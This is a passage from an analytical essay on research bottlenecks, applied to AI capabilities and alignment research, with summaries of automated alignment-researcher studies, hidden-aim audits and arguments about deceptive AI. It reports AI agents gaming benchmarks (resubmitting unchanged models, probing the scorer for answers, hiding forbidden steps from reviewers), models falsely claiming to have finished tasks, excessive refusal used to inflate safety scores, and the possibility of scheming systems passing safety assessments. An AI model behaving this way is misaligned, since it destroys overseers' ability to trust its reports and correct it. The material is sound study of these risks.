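| Early test scores predict individual success | Expected, if able people win access to tests | Expected | Expected |

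The last three rows don't distinguish between the explanations, although people cite them more often than the others. Anyone with a database of publications can show that output is skewed or that each researcher produces less than before. Departures and arrivals are more informative, but only if they happen for outside reasons and the analyst counts the output of the whole field. Most studies count the output of individuals or departments instead.

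The clearest field-wide evidence suggests that the subfields that lost a star researcher and American mathematics were not simply short of able people. But institutions explain both results at least as well as poor tests do. Many capable people may be unwilling to enter a field or unable to find posts in it.

Researchers who change jobs could provide better evidence. If a top researcher moves to a laboratory with much worse instruments and her output collapses, her success depended heavily on being able to test her ideas. If she still does well, and the laboratory she left declines despite its better equipment, ability is the more likely limit. People choose when and where to move, so an analyst would need many such cases, preferably ones where a closure or a family illness forced the move.

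## How are the signs combined, and what do they say about research on AI capabilities?

An analyst who has gathered evidence on a field's tests, tools, people and prices still has to decide which limit explains all of it. This is harder than it sounds, because almost every sign has a second explanation, and it is easy to notice only those that support a favourite diagnosis. Working through the evidence in a fixed order reduces that risk:

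1. Choose the outcome before looking at the evidence, preferably one that people outside the field can use or check.
2. Record how long the field's tests take, what they cost and how well they predict that outcome.
3. Look for outside events that changed access to a tool, or that added or removed researchers, and measure what happened to the output of the whole field.
4. Compare what the field pays for a little more testing with what it pays for slightly better people.
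5. Ask which single limit explains the whole pattern, and which observation fits that explanation worst. Harder problems, lack of money and bad institutions are candidates too.

| Sign | If validation binds | If researcher ability binds | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backlog | Promising ideas wait for a test | Instruments wait for ideas | The waiting ideas may be poor |
| Latency and cost | Tests take up most of the time or money | Thinking takes up most of it | A slow test may be the best one possible |
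| Predictive validity | Early tests predict the outcome badly | Tests predict well, but few candidates are good | Hardly anyone measures validity, and pass rates don't reveal it |
| A new tool or dataset | Good results soon rise, including from newcomers | Little changes, or only the top groups gain | Papers increase whenever work gets cheaper |
| Leading researchers leave or arrive | The field's output barely changes | It falls or rises for years | Most studies count individuals or departments |
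| Prices | Groups pay heavily for tests and data | Employers outbid one another for a few people | Pay scales and free allocation hide scarcity |
| Workarounds | Researchers build proxies and simulations | Laboratories automate or simplify hard work | People also automate work simply because it is cheap to do so |

Each sign changes the odds between the two diagnoses, but an analyst can multiply these changes only if the signs are independent. Suppose three signs are each twice as likely when validation is the limit. If the odds start even, three independent signs would raise them to eight to one in favor of validation. If all three signs come from the same citation database, they may provide little more evidence than one sign, and the odds would then be closer to two to one.

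Sometimes no single limit fits because the field is really several fields. It then helps to run the procedure separately on the parts with cheap tests and the parts with expensive ones. Research on AI capabilities, which aims to make AI models able to do more, is a good example.

### Fast tests and expensive runs

The results of AI capabilities research are easier to measure than those of most fields. One measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single number that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many test scores. Another is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when researchers find a way to train an equally good model with less computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2 at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

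Some tests are also very quick. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time, people can see within minutes whether a change helped. The news site The Decoder reports that 82 improvements have made training 33 times as fast. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates that each 1 per cent gain took about 16 hours of human work, but considers this figure very uncertain. Most of the time went on ideas that failed. With tests this quick, contestants are probably short of good ideas, or else the code has become hard to improve because so many people have already worked on it.

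Experiments on large models cost far more than experiments on small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. They also cite Gundlach and colleagues, who estimate that better algorithms raised efficiency 1.5-fold a year in small models but 2.5-fold a year in the largest. Small experiments can't fully replace large ones, because some improvements evidently help mainly at large scale, and a researcher who tested them only on a small model might wrongly discard them.

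### What AI companies pay for

If a company divides its research budget well, each input's share of spending shows how much 1 per cent more of that input would speed up research, as in Jones's model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. By that estimate, 1 per cent more research labour would speed up research by about a third of a per cent, and 1 per cent more of everything else, mainly computing, would speed it up by about two-thirds of a per cent.

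These shares reflect what companies believe each input is worth, and those beliefs could be wrong. The shares are also incomplete, because there is hardly any public data on how much companies spend running AI models to do research.

AI companies have also made some very large pay offers to well-known researchers since 2025. These offers may reflect a scarcity of ability, but pay at the very top could also be high if computing were the limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher decides how to use $1 billion of computing a year, and her choices get 5 per cent more out of it than the next candidate's would. She is worth an extra $50 million a year to the company because computing is so expensive. A better test would be whether pay has risen as fast for researchers who don't control large computing budgets.

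AI companies have meanwhile been hiring many more people and buying many more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, while the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

### Can more thinking replace computing?

Good researchers can save computing by choosing experiments carefully and trying them on small models first. Eventually, though, someone has to run the large experiment. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour can replace computing, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, from this relationship:

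ln(research computing / staff) = σ · ln(wage / price of computing) + constant

If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing, a company uses about σ per cent more computing per employee. Plenty of one input can make up for a lack of the other when σ is above 1, but the scarcer input holds research back when σ is below 1. The bottleneck parameter θ equals (σ − 1)/σ, so θ is −1 when σ is 0.5.

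Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers depending on how they measured computing. They estimated σ at 2.58 when they used the raw amount, and at −0.10 when they used the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, but the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment at that scale became more expensive. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. They would do this either if computing were a cheap replacement for labour or if they needed the increasingly expensive experiments.

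Suppose labour and computing start out equally important, and labour then grows a hundredfold while computing stays the same. Research effort would grow about 35-fold under the σ estimate of 2.58, but hardly at all under the estimate close to zero.

Neither estimate is reliable. The staff figures don't separate researchers from people in operations or product teams. Whitfill and Wu also assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that research computing was a third of training computing at every company in every year. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, since it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. The estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, which may define research computing differently, implies that OpenAI used nine times as much computing on experiments as on final training runs in 2024. Whitfill and Wu are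 among Cunningham's co-authors, and in their joint paper they call the earlier findings inconclusive.

### How much a better model speeds up research

AI models now do some of the research that produces better AI models, so another approach is to ask how much faster research becomes as the models improve. Cunningham and colleagues worked out when this feedback would be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without any more staff or computing:

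return to research × effect of capabilities on research effort × effect of efficiency on capabilities > 1

They set the first term at 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They set the third at 6.5, based on how the Epoch index rises with the computing power used in training. The middle term must then be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

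The actual gain appears to be smaller than 15 per cent per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. If they are right, the gain is about 9 per cent per point. A gain of 15 per cent per point would have made them about nine times as productive.

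Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also describes only people's own work, which is just part of research, so the gain for research as a whole would be even smaller. But they think the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out crossing the threshold soon. Their threshold is for self-sustaining acceleration, a much stricter test than whether extra ability helps. Even a few per cent per point adds up when models improve by many points a year.

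### More code, but not twice the progress

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own, have given AI companies a large new supply of labour in little more than a year. If labour had been the main limit on capabilities research, that research should have sped up a great deal.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, which describe its own staff and code. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI.

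Anthropic has since published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or did large parts of the task in more than 90 per cent of the work, but it wasn't fully autonomous in any area. The company based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

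Yet Anthropic doesn't think its overall progress has doubled in speed. In a research note on the company's figures, METR (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, sped up research and development by "well short of" a factor of two. In the system card (safety report) published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration attributable to AI and was not close to replacing Anthropic's research scientists and engineers.

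Some of the evidence behind such conclusions isn't public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It drew partly on an unpublished Anthropic document, which included some results of internal monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research.

### Is computing the limit?

A shortage of computing could account for the gap between these figures. If labour makes up a third of research spending and people become four times as productive, research speeds up by a factor of only 1.33 when the budget for each task is fixed, or 1.44 when the company can move money between tasks and θ is −1. Both factors are well below two. If labour's share were two-thirds, the factor would be 2 to 2.25, so the explanation depends heavily on a share that AI companies don't publish. METR's note includes a guess that overall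 research would become twice as fast when researchers were about 3.5 times as productive.

Anthropic also reports that its employees now come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. It argues that large-scale progress depends mostly on how fast researchers can run experiments, how many they can run at once and how quickly they get results. But a backlog of ideas is a sign of scarce testing only if the ideas are good, and Anthropic doesn't report how many are.

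A shortage of computing can be a shortage of labour rather than of validation, because companies use computing both to test ideas and to run the agents that write code and analyse results. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

### Is judgement the limit?

Anthropic says Claude still falls well short of people in choosing goals. The company took 129 real research sessions in which the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point and asked them to suggest the next step. A separate Claude model, which was given the outcome of each session, compared these suggestions with the researcher's choice. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion as better 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. In another 127 cases, where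 the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions as better only about 20 per cent of the time. The models seem better at avoiding some human mistakes than at matching people's best decisions.

If people still have to make such decisions, they limit how much the rest of the work can achieve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for this limit. If AI can do a share α of research tasks and only people can do the others, then even with unlimited computing:

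maximum research capacity = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

L is what the people could achieve without AI, and σ, which must be below 1 here, measures how easily progress on one task can replace progress on another. With a σ of 0.5, even unlimited AI labour for 26 per cent of tasks would raise capacity by a factor of 1.8 at most, while for 80 per cent of tasks the factor could be up to 25. Neither of Anthropic's percentages measures α, because code is only part of research and a person still supervises the work that Claude leads.

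Anthropic reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck now that Claude writes so much code. Review is a kind of validation, but it also depends on able reviewers, so a company could ease the bottleneck by hiring good engineers or by building better automatic checks. Anthropic estimates that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

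### Are the measurements misleading?

The amount of code may have grown much faster than useful research. METR's note suggests that AI might use more than twice as many lines as a person for the same job. AI may also speed people up most on code they wouldn't have bothered to write before, which is worth much less than their usual work. Anthropic agrees that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

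Progress might also have sped up unnoticed, since better research in the spring can take months to reach a finished model. Outside estimates of algorithmic progress are too imprecise to show whether it has, partly because information on the computing used to train models since 2024 is scarce. The estimates cited by Cunningham and colleagues range from a 1.5-fold yearly gain in efficiency, for the first stage of training small models, to a tenfold gain for the whole process. If the pace doubled, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, which is still within that range.

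### Which explanation fits best

Computing is the simplest explanation for why large-scale research hasn't doubled in speed, because labour's share of spending can explain this even if AI's judgement is good. It fits less well where experiments need little computing. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 to improve on a highly optimised record in the NanoGPT speedrun, but they made only small contributions. In one of Anthropic's tests, by contrast, Mythos Preview made the code for training a small model run about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. That code had much more room for improvement. AI labour may use up the easy gains quickly, leaving problems that need better ideas or are simply hard.

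Progress could therefore be very uneven. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with work that is cheap to check, such as making a trained model run more efficiently, than with new model designs, which are expensive to test.

They also suggest comparing the limits directly by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing, or both. If doubling computing alone would help almost as much as doubling both, computing is the limit. Because this question covers only the number of researchers, managers should also say how much more they could achieve if all their current researchers were as good as their best few. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking how companies divide their spending and how researchers spend their time. A researcher who spends most of the week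 waiting for large experiments needs more computing, while one who has computing to spare but can't decide what to run needs better ideas.

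## What do the signs show for alignment research on today's AI models?

Alignment researchers can often test an idea on a current model within hours. In two studies from 2026, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere handed much of this work to *automated alignment researchers*, AI agents that propose, run and score alignment experiments. The agents made ideas and labour much easier to get but didn't change the tests, so results should have improved quickly if a shortage of ideas had been holding the field back. If poor tests were the problem, higher scores shouldn't have led to better-behaved models.

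### Ten faults with ready-made tests

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten faults that researchers could already measure. For each fault, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). Another benchmark, which the agents never saw, showed whether the improvement carried over to new material.

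| Fault | What the model does | What the unseen benchmark covered |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Longer conversations with false assumptions |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request in disguise | A new family of disguises |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or tool output | Tasks in which the model uses tools |
| Power seeking | Grabs advantages by covert or harmful means | New text-adventure games |
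| Deception | States something it knows to be false | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | New scenes and occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it shouldn't | Cases under European privacy law |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task | Games that pit reward against ethics |
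| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Science questions |

Chen and colleagues tried to fix these faults in small models with roughly two to seven billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, reading published research, proposing training methods and sharing their results. Each method had about 30 minutes to train the model on one processor. The agents scored roughly 150 methods per fault, so an agent spent at most about 1.6 hours per method on average.

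The score for a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of the gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If a model resists 60 per cent of jailbreaks before training and 80 per cent afterwards, the method has closed half the gap to 100 per cent. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark. Closing 80, 50 and 20 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks gives 43 per cent, and a method that brings no improvement on one benchmark scores zero overall, whatever it does on the others.

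For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark. The gains persisted when Chen and colleagues applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also tested the models with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents conversations meant to provoke a fault and an AI judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The trained models scored better than the untrained ones for almost every fault.

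The training that brought this improvement also made the models worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their samples were too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points.

### Agents against experienced researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people to propose ideas. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours to write each proposal and produced 30, covering seven faults. Chen and colleagues then turned the proposals into working methods and scored them on the same benchmarks.

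The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven faults, and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. For three of the faults, though, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities, so the agents had little to beat. For the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to overtake the best human idea.

An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the processors used for training, while one researcher working the full eight hours would cost $1,200.

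The comparison favours the agents in two ways. They could see how each method scored and then improve it, while the researchers had to submit ideas without testing them. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, while the researchers submitted only about four ideas per fault. If every method were equally good, the highest of 150 scores would still be about 2.6 standard deviations of noise too high, and the highest of four about one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

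The agents may have won because they had feedback, even if their ideas were no better. For deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method were both based on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. The agents then had many chances to refine the details.

Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't help either. Chen and colleagues found that 30 runs that began with a researcher's proposal reached similar scores to 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Requiring more original ideas had mixed effects. When an AI judge rejected any proposal it didn't rate as surprising enough, the winning method for power seeking did much better in the Petri audits, but the one for sycophancy did worse.

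These results suggest that there is no shortage of workable ideas for fixing faults that researchers can already measure, but they don't show that human ideas are worthless. The agents had read the published research, and 98 per cent of their sycophancy methods built on one published approach. Chen and colleagues also note that researchers at leading AI companies might have had more time, resources and motivation to develop stronger ideas.

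A monitor caught agents cheating on 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a higher score by chance. Others copied a benchmark's format into their training data or hid a forbidden step from the reviewer. None of these methods were among the reported results, but the monitor was also an AI model and could have missed some cheating.

### Fast feedback from a narrow test

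Fast feedback helped little when the agents had only one benchmark to improve. In one experiment on prompt injection, their winning method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2 per cent of the gap on a second benchmark for the same fault and made the model worse on a third.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team trying to improve scores on a different benchmark. The median agent closed 69, 24 and 79 per cent of the gap on the three benchmarks. But each team's winning method changed the average score by no more than 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, when tested on three benchmarks the team hadn't used.

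This fits the screening model. The agents could test many candidates quickly, but a high score on one benchmark was almost no evidence about the wider fault, and fast testing can't make up for a validity close to zero.

A model can also do well on some jailbreak benchmarks by refusing nearly everything. On one, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80 per cent of the gap, compared with 29 per cent for methods that didn't. Chen and colleagues had expected this and rejected the methods that relied on excessive refusals.

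The same check mattered in a larger experiment, where twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring version got 48 points out of 100 but refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed every check got 22. Without the check, the agents would have chosen a model that looked much safer mainly because it refused more requests.

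In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 per cent in Petri audits, compared with 72 per cent for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 training examples, while published training pipelines for other models have used hundreds of thousands or more. But Sonnet 5 was trying to improve results on that kind of audit, and the score covers only ten faults, so the two models may differ more in other respects.

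Higher scores may stop being useful even when agents have several benchmarks. For prompt injection, the untrained model had an average Petri rating of 8.7, which a mid-ranked method lowered to 2.5 and the winning method lowered to 2.1. For deception, the mid-ranked and winning methods did about equally well. Chen and colleagues checked only four methods for each of these faults, and the models were small, so they may have been close to the safest behaviour they could learn. But if the pattern is general, finding methods that score higher would add little without better benchmarks.

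### Weak teachers and strong students

The other study concerns how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Burns and colleagues turned this into an experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a strong model on a weaker model's answers, including its mistakes, and measured how close the strong model came to what it could do with correct answers:

performance gap recovered = (strong model with weak teacher − weak model) / (strong model with correct answers − weak model)

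Suppose the weak model gets 60 per cent of questions right and the strong model would get 80 per cent after training on correct answers. If the strong model gets 75 per cent after training on the weak model's answers, it has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

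The agents again had some advantages. They worked for 800 hours in total, could invent new methods, and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some exploited this by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answers. On a separate coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge, so they didn't need the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks, although they had worked hard to make the tasks difficult to cheat on.

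The agents' methods didn't always work on other tasks or models. Wen and colleagues tried two of them on mathematics and coding tasks. The best method worked on both, but the other failed on coding. They also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's own training systems, and the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they hadn't adapted it well enough, so this one attempt doesn't rule out the idea for larger models.

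Giving the agents different research directions helped a lot in Wen and colleagues' study, but not in the later study by Chen and colleagues. Without assigned directions, Wen and colleagues' agents soon settled on the same few approaches. The two results may be compatible, because Wen and colleagues supplied broad directions, while Chen and colleagues supplied detailed proposals. In earlier trials, Wen and colleagues had found that detailed ideas written by Claude led to much worse results than broad directions. The agents in the later study also used a newer model and began with a shared review of published methods, so they may have needed less guidance.

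Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. They want measures on which agents can score higher without merely learning the quirks of a particular test.

### Models with a planted aim

Benchmarks mostly measure faults that researchers already know to look for. Testing whether an auditor can find an unknown fault is harder, because nobody has a correct answer to compare with the auditor's report. Researchers can create a known answer by training a model to have a hidden aim, then asking auditors who don't know the aim to find it.

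*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier exercises of this kind. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how others scored its work and to conceal that aim. Three of the four teams that audited the model found the aim. In the other, auditors tried to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests, but seeing only the models' inputs and outputs wasn't enough.

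Such exercises are hard to repeat, because few people have the skills and nobody can search for the same aim again after learning what it is. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess.

The investigator could make ten guesses about each target model, and succeeded if any of them was right. It found the hidden behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts when it could only chat with the target. It succeeded in 58 per cent with the best additional tool, which used another AI model to write many passages for the target to continue.

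Success depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51 per cent of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22 per cent on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. A developer who tried a new auditing tool only on the easiest models could greatly overestimate how well it works. Nobody knows which group is most like a future model that develops a hidden aim without anyone planting it.

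The investigator also missed behaviours when it had good evidence of them. For example, one model grew more enthusiastic over the course of a conversation. A tool gave the investigator summaries that described this directly, but the investigator concluded that the model was sycophantic. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, as the investigator. A more capable one might have done better with the same tools, so better judgement could still improve audits.

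Some alignment researchers have released their models publicly. In a few years, an analyst could check whether auditing methods improved faster as a result and whether newcomers produced many of the improvements, as happened after biologists got easier access to engineered mice.

### Who is hard to hire

By a rough count, about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, about twice as many as in 2022. The true number is probably higher, because many people do similar work at universities and other organisations that don't describe it as AI safety. The training programme MATS says it has supported 446 researchers in four years, and that about 80 per cent of its former participants now work in AI safety or security.

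Organisations nevertheless struggle to fill senior posts. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders, and concluded that many talented junior researchers were entering the field but too few senior ones could supervise them. Organisations therefore tended to hire only people who needed little supervision, even when they had money for more staff. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of posts on hiring, also describes a field with many young researchers and few mentors.

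In BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, managers likewise said people who could lead work independently were the hardest to find. In Santos and Hani's terms, the problem would be poor quality of skill more than a shortage of skilled people.

But such complaints are weak evidence in any field, and both MATS and BlueDot train people for these jobs. Some of the missing skills also have little to do with research ability. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) calls research management a substantial bottleneck but says a good manager often doesn't need to be a great researcher.

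The interviews are more informative about which research skills are scarce. MATS calls "research taste" perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. This is the ability to choose promising directions, plan projects of a sensible size and decide what matters most. Most of the technical organisations interviewed expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments.

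Employers also struggle to judge this skill. Some told MATS that a three-month project is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close supervision. Finding out whether someone chooses good problems takes much longer than testing a training method, which may take an hour.

### Deciding what to measure

Wen and colleagues say they have many more exciting research directions than people to pursue them. This suggests a shortage of labour more than of ideas, and agents can already do some of the work cheaply. For faults that researchers can measure well, neither the speed of testing nor the supply of ideas now seems to be the main limit.

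The experiments by Chen and colleagues come close to comparing the two constraints directly. Adding ideas from experienced researchers made no noticeable difference to the agents' scores. Using several benchmarks instead of one seems to have made the improvements much more likely to carry over to new tests. The size of this benefit is uncertain because the single-benchmark experiments covered only two faults, but the results suggest that a wider range of good measures would help more than more proposals.

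Choosing those measures is a validation problem, but it also takes ability. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its questions and 25 model replies to check that it measured the intended behaviour. They also had to realise that a model could appear safer by refusing harmless requests. Researchers who are good at anticipating such problems could speed up the field even if agents produce most of the training methods.

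There is much less evidence about faults that researchers can't yet measure, because both studies chose problems that a computer could score. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have no score to improve when a fault is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Other faults may appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for several days. Researchers would then need many long runs to see whether a method worked, and alignment research would lose much of its current advantage in speed.

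## What can tests on today's models tell us about far more capable systems?

AI agents can now find ways to reduce well-measured faults in small models within days. Nobody knows whether those methods would also work on far more capable systems. Much of the disagreement about how hard alignment will be is about whether results on today's models will carry over to those systems, since even pessimists can think well of current models. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as an internal document at Anthropic, describes most current models as pretty well aligned.

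### The first critical try

In a 2022 essay, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has published in revised form as *AGI Ruin*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". This is the first time anyone runs an AI system intelligent enough that it would kill everyone if misaligned. Developers can learn a lot from weaker systems first, but they can't learn from a mistake that kills everyone. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that alignment is impossible. He thinks people would work out which ideas work if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

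He argues that developers can only correct bad behaviour where it does little harm, so they do all their training in safe conditions, but the finished system has to behave well in dangerous ones. A more intelligent system also has more options, so it may develop faults that weaker systems never had, or a fault may return after an early fix seemed to remove it.

Yudkowsky's main example is deliberate deception. A system that behaved well only to satisfy its developers would look aligned in every safe test. He guesses that, as systems become more capable, this fault appears about as early as the average fault. If so, around half of the other faults would first appear in systems that might already be disguising their behaviour.

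Researchers can try to produce such faults early, as Sheshadri and colleagues did when they trained models to have hidden behaviours. Yudkowsky accepts that this helps, but only if researchers foresee all the dangerous faults, create them in the laboratory and find remedies that still work on the real ones.

### How trial and error can miss a problem

Most engineers build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth (2022) argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that this approach can fail even without a sudden jump in capability or a deceptive AI. One of his examples is a software company that pays its developers to reduce the number of error messages on a manager's dashboard. The developers stop the program from reporting errors, and customers have as much trouble as before. Wentworth thinks that training a model on people's ratings of its answers has a similar effect, because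 it favours mistakes that the raters don't notice.

People may also not know what to look for, or may have to wait too long to see it. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but no short laboratory test would have revealed the damage it did to people over decades. Some goals are hard to measure. A campaign can count the voters an AI persuaded, but it can't easily tell whether the AI helped them make a choice they would endorse on reflection.

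Wentworth concludes that research should concentrate on cases where trial and error fails, since humanity will probably survive the others anyway. This argument doesn't show that such cases are likely. It also depends on developers fixing the problems they can see, which they don't always do.

A later reply, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, asks whether developers could start with a fairly powerful AI that usually accepts correction and carefully improve it until it always does. Even its author thinks trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless and would probably fail.

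### Safety assessments built from proxies

Companies hope that AI agents will do more and more of the alignment research on their successors. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute examine this plan in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). In the process they model, people and copies of Agent N study the next system, Agent N+1, and estimate the probability that it isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2.

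Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it. They argue that the developer could still end up confident in a misaligned system, for four connected reasons.

Nobody can directly measure whether a powerful system would cause serious harm, because a developer can't put it in a position to do so just to find out. Researchers have to use proxies instead, such as honesty tests, experiments on models with planted faults and measurements of a model's internal activity.

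Someone then has to judge what the proxies imply about the real system, and experts can be systematically wrong about this. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, although they had no good evidence for it. If developers train agents on people's ratings of such judgements, the agents will learn to make the mistakes that people miss.

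The errors in different studies may also be correlated, because the studies share assumptions and methods, and the agents share training data. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a new model is scheming. Ten studies then give reassuring results, each of which had an 80 per cent chance if the model was safe and a 40 per cent chance if it was scheming. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption, which would let a scheming model pass them as easily as a safe one, the chance falls only to about 9 per cent, and another thousand studies with the same assumption would hardly reduce it further.

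Finally, research fields usually correct bad judgement as evidence accumulates. Physicists gave up the aether after experiments and a better theory contradicted it, and they could take as long as they needed. But a developer who deploys a misaligned system because of a mistaken assessment may not get a chance to correct it.

Human researchers make mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to find. Agents produce more work than people can review, and their mistakes can be unfamiliar. For example, an agent might choose a file name that reveals a scheming test to the model being tested. Agents might also eventually rely on arguments that no human can follow.

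The paper reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29 per cent of samples. These figures show that models can produce false results when a task is too hard, but not that reviewers would miss them. The paper doesn't estimate how often such errors would slip through, and it acknowledges that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

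### Which alignment research people can evaluate

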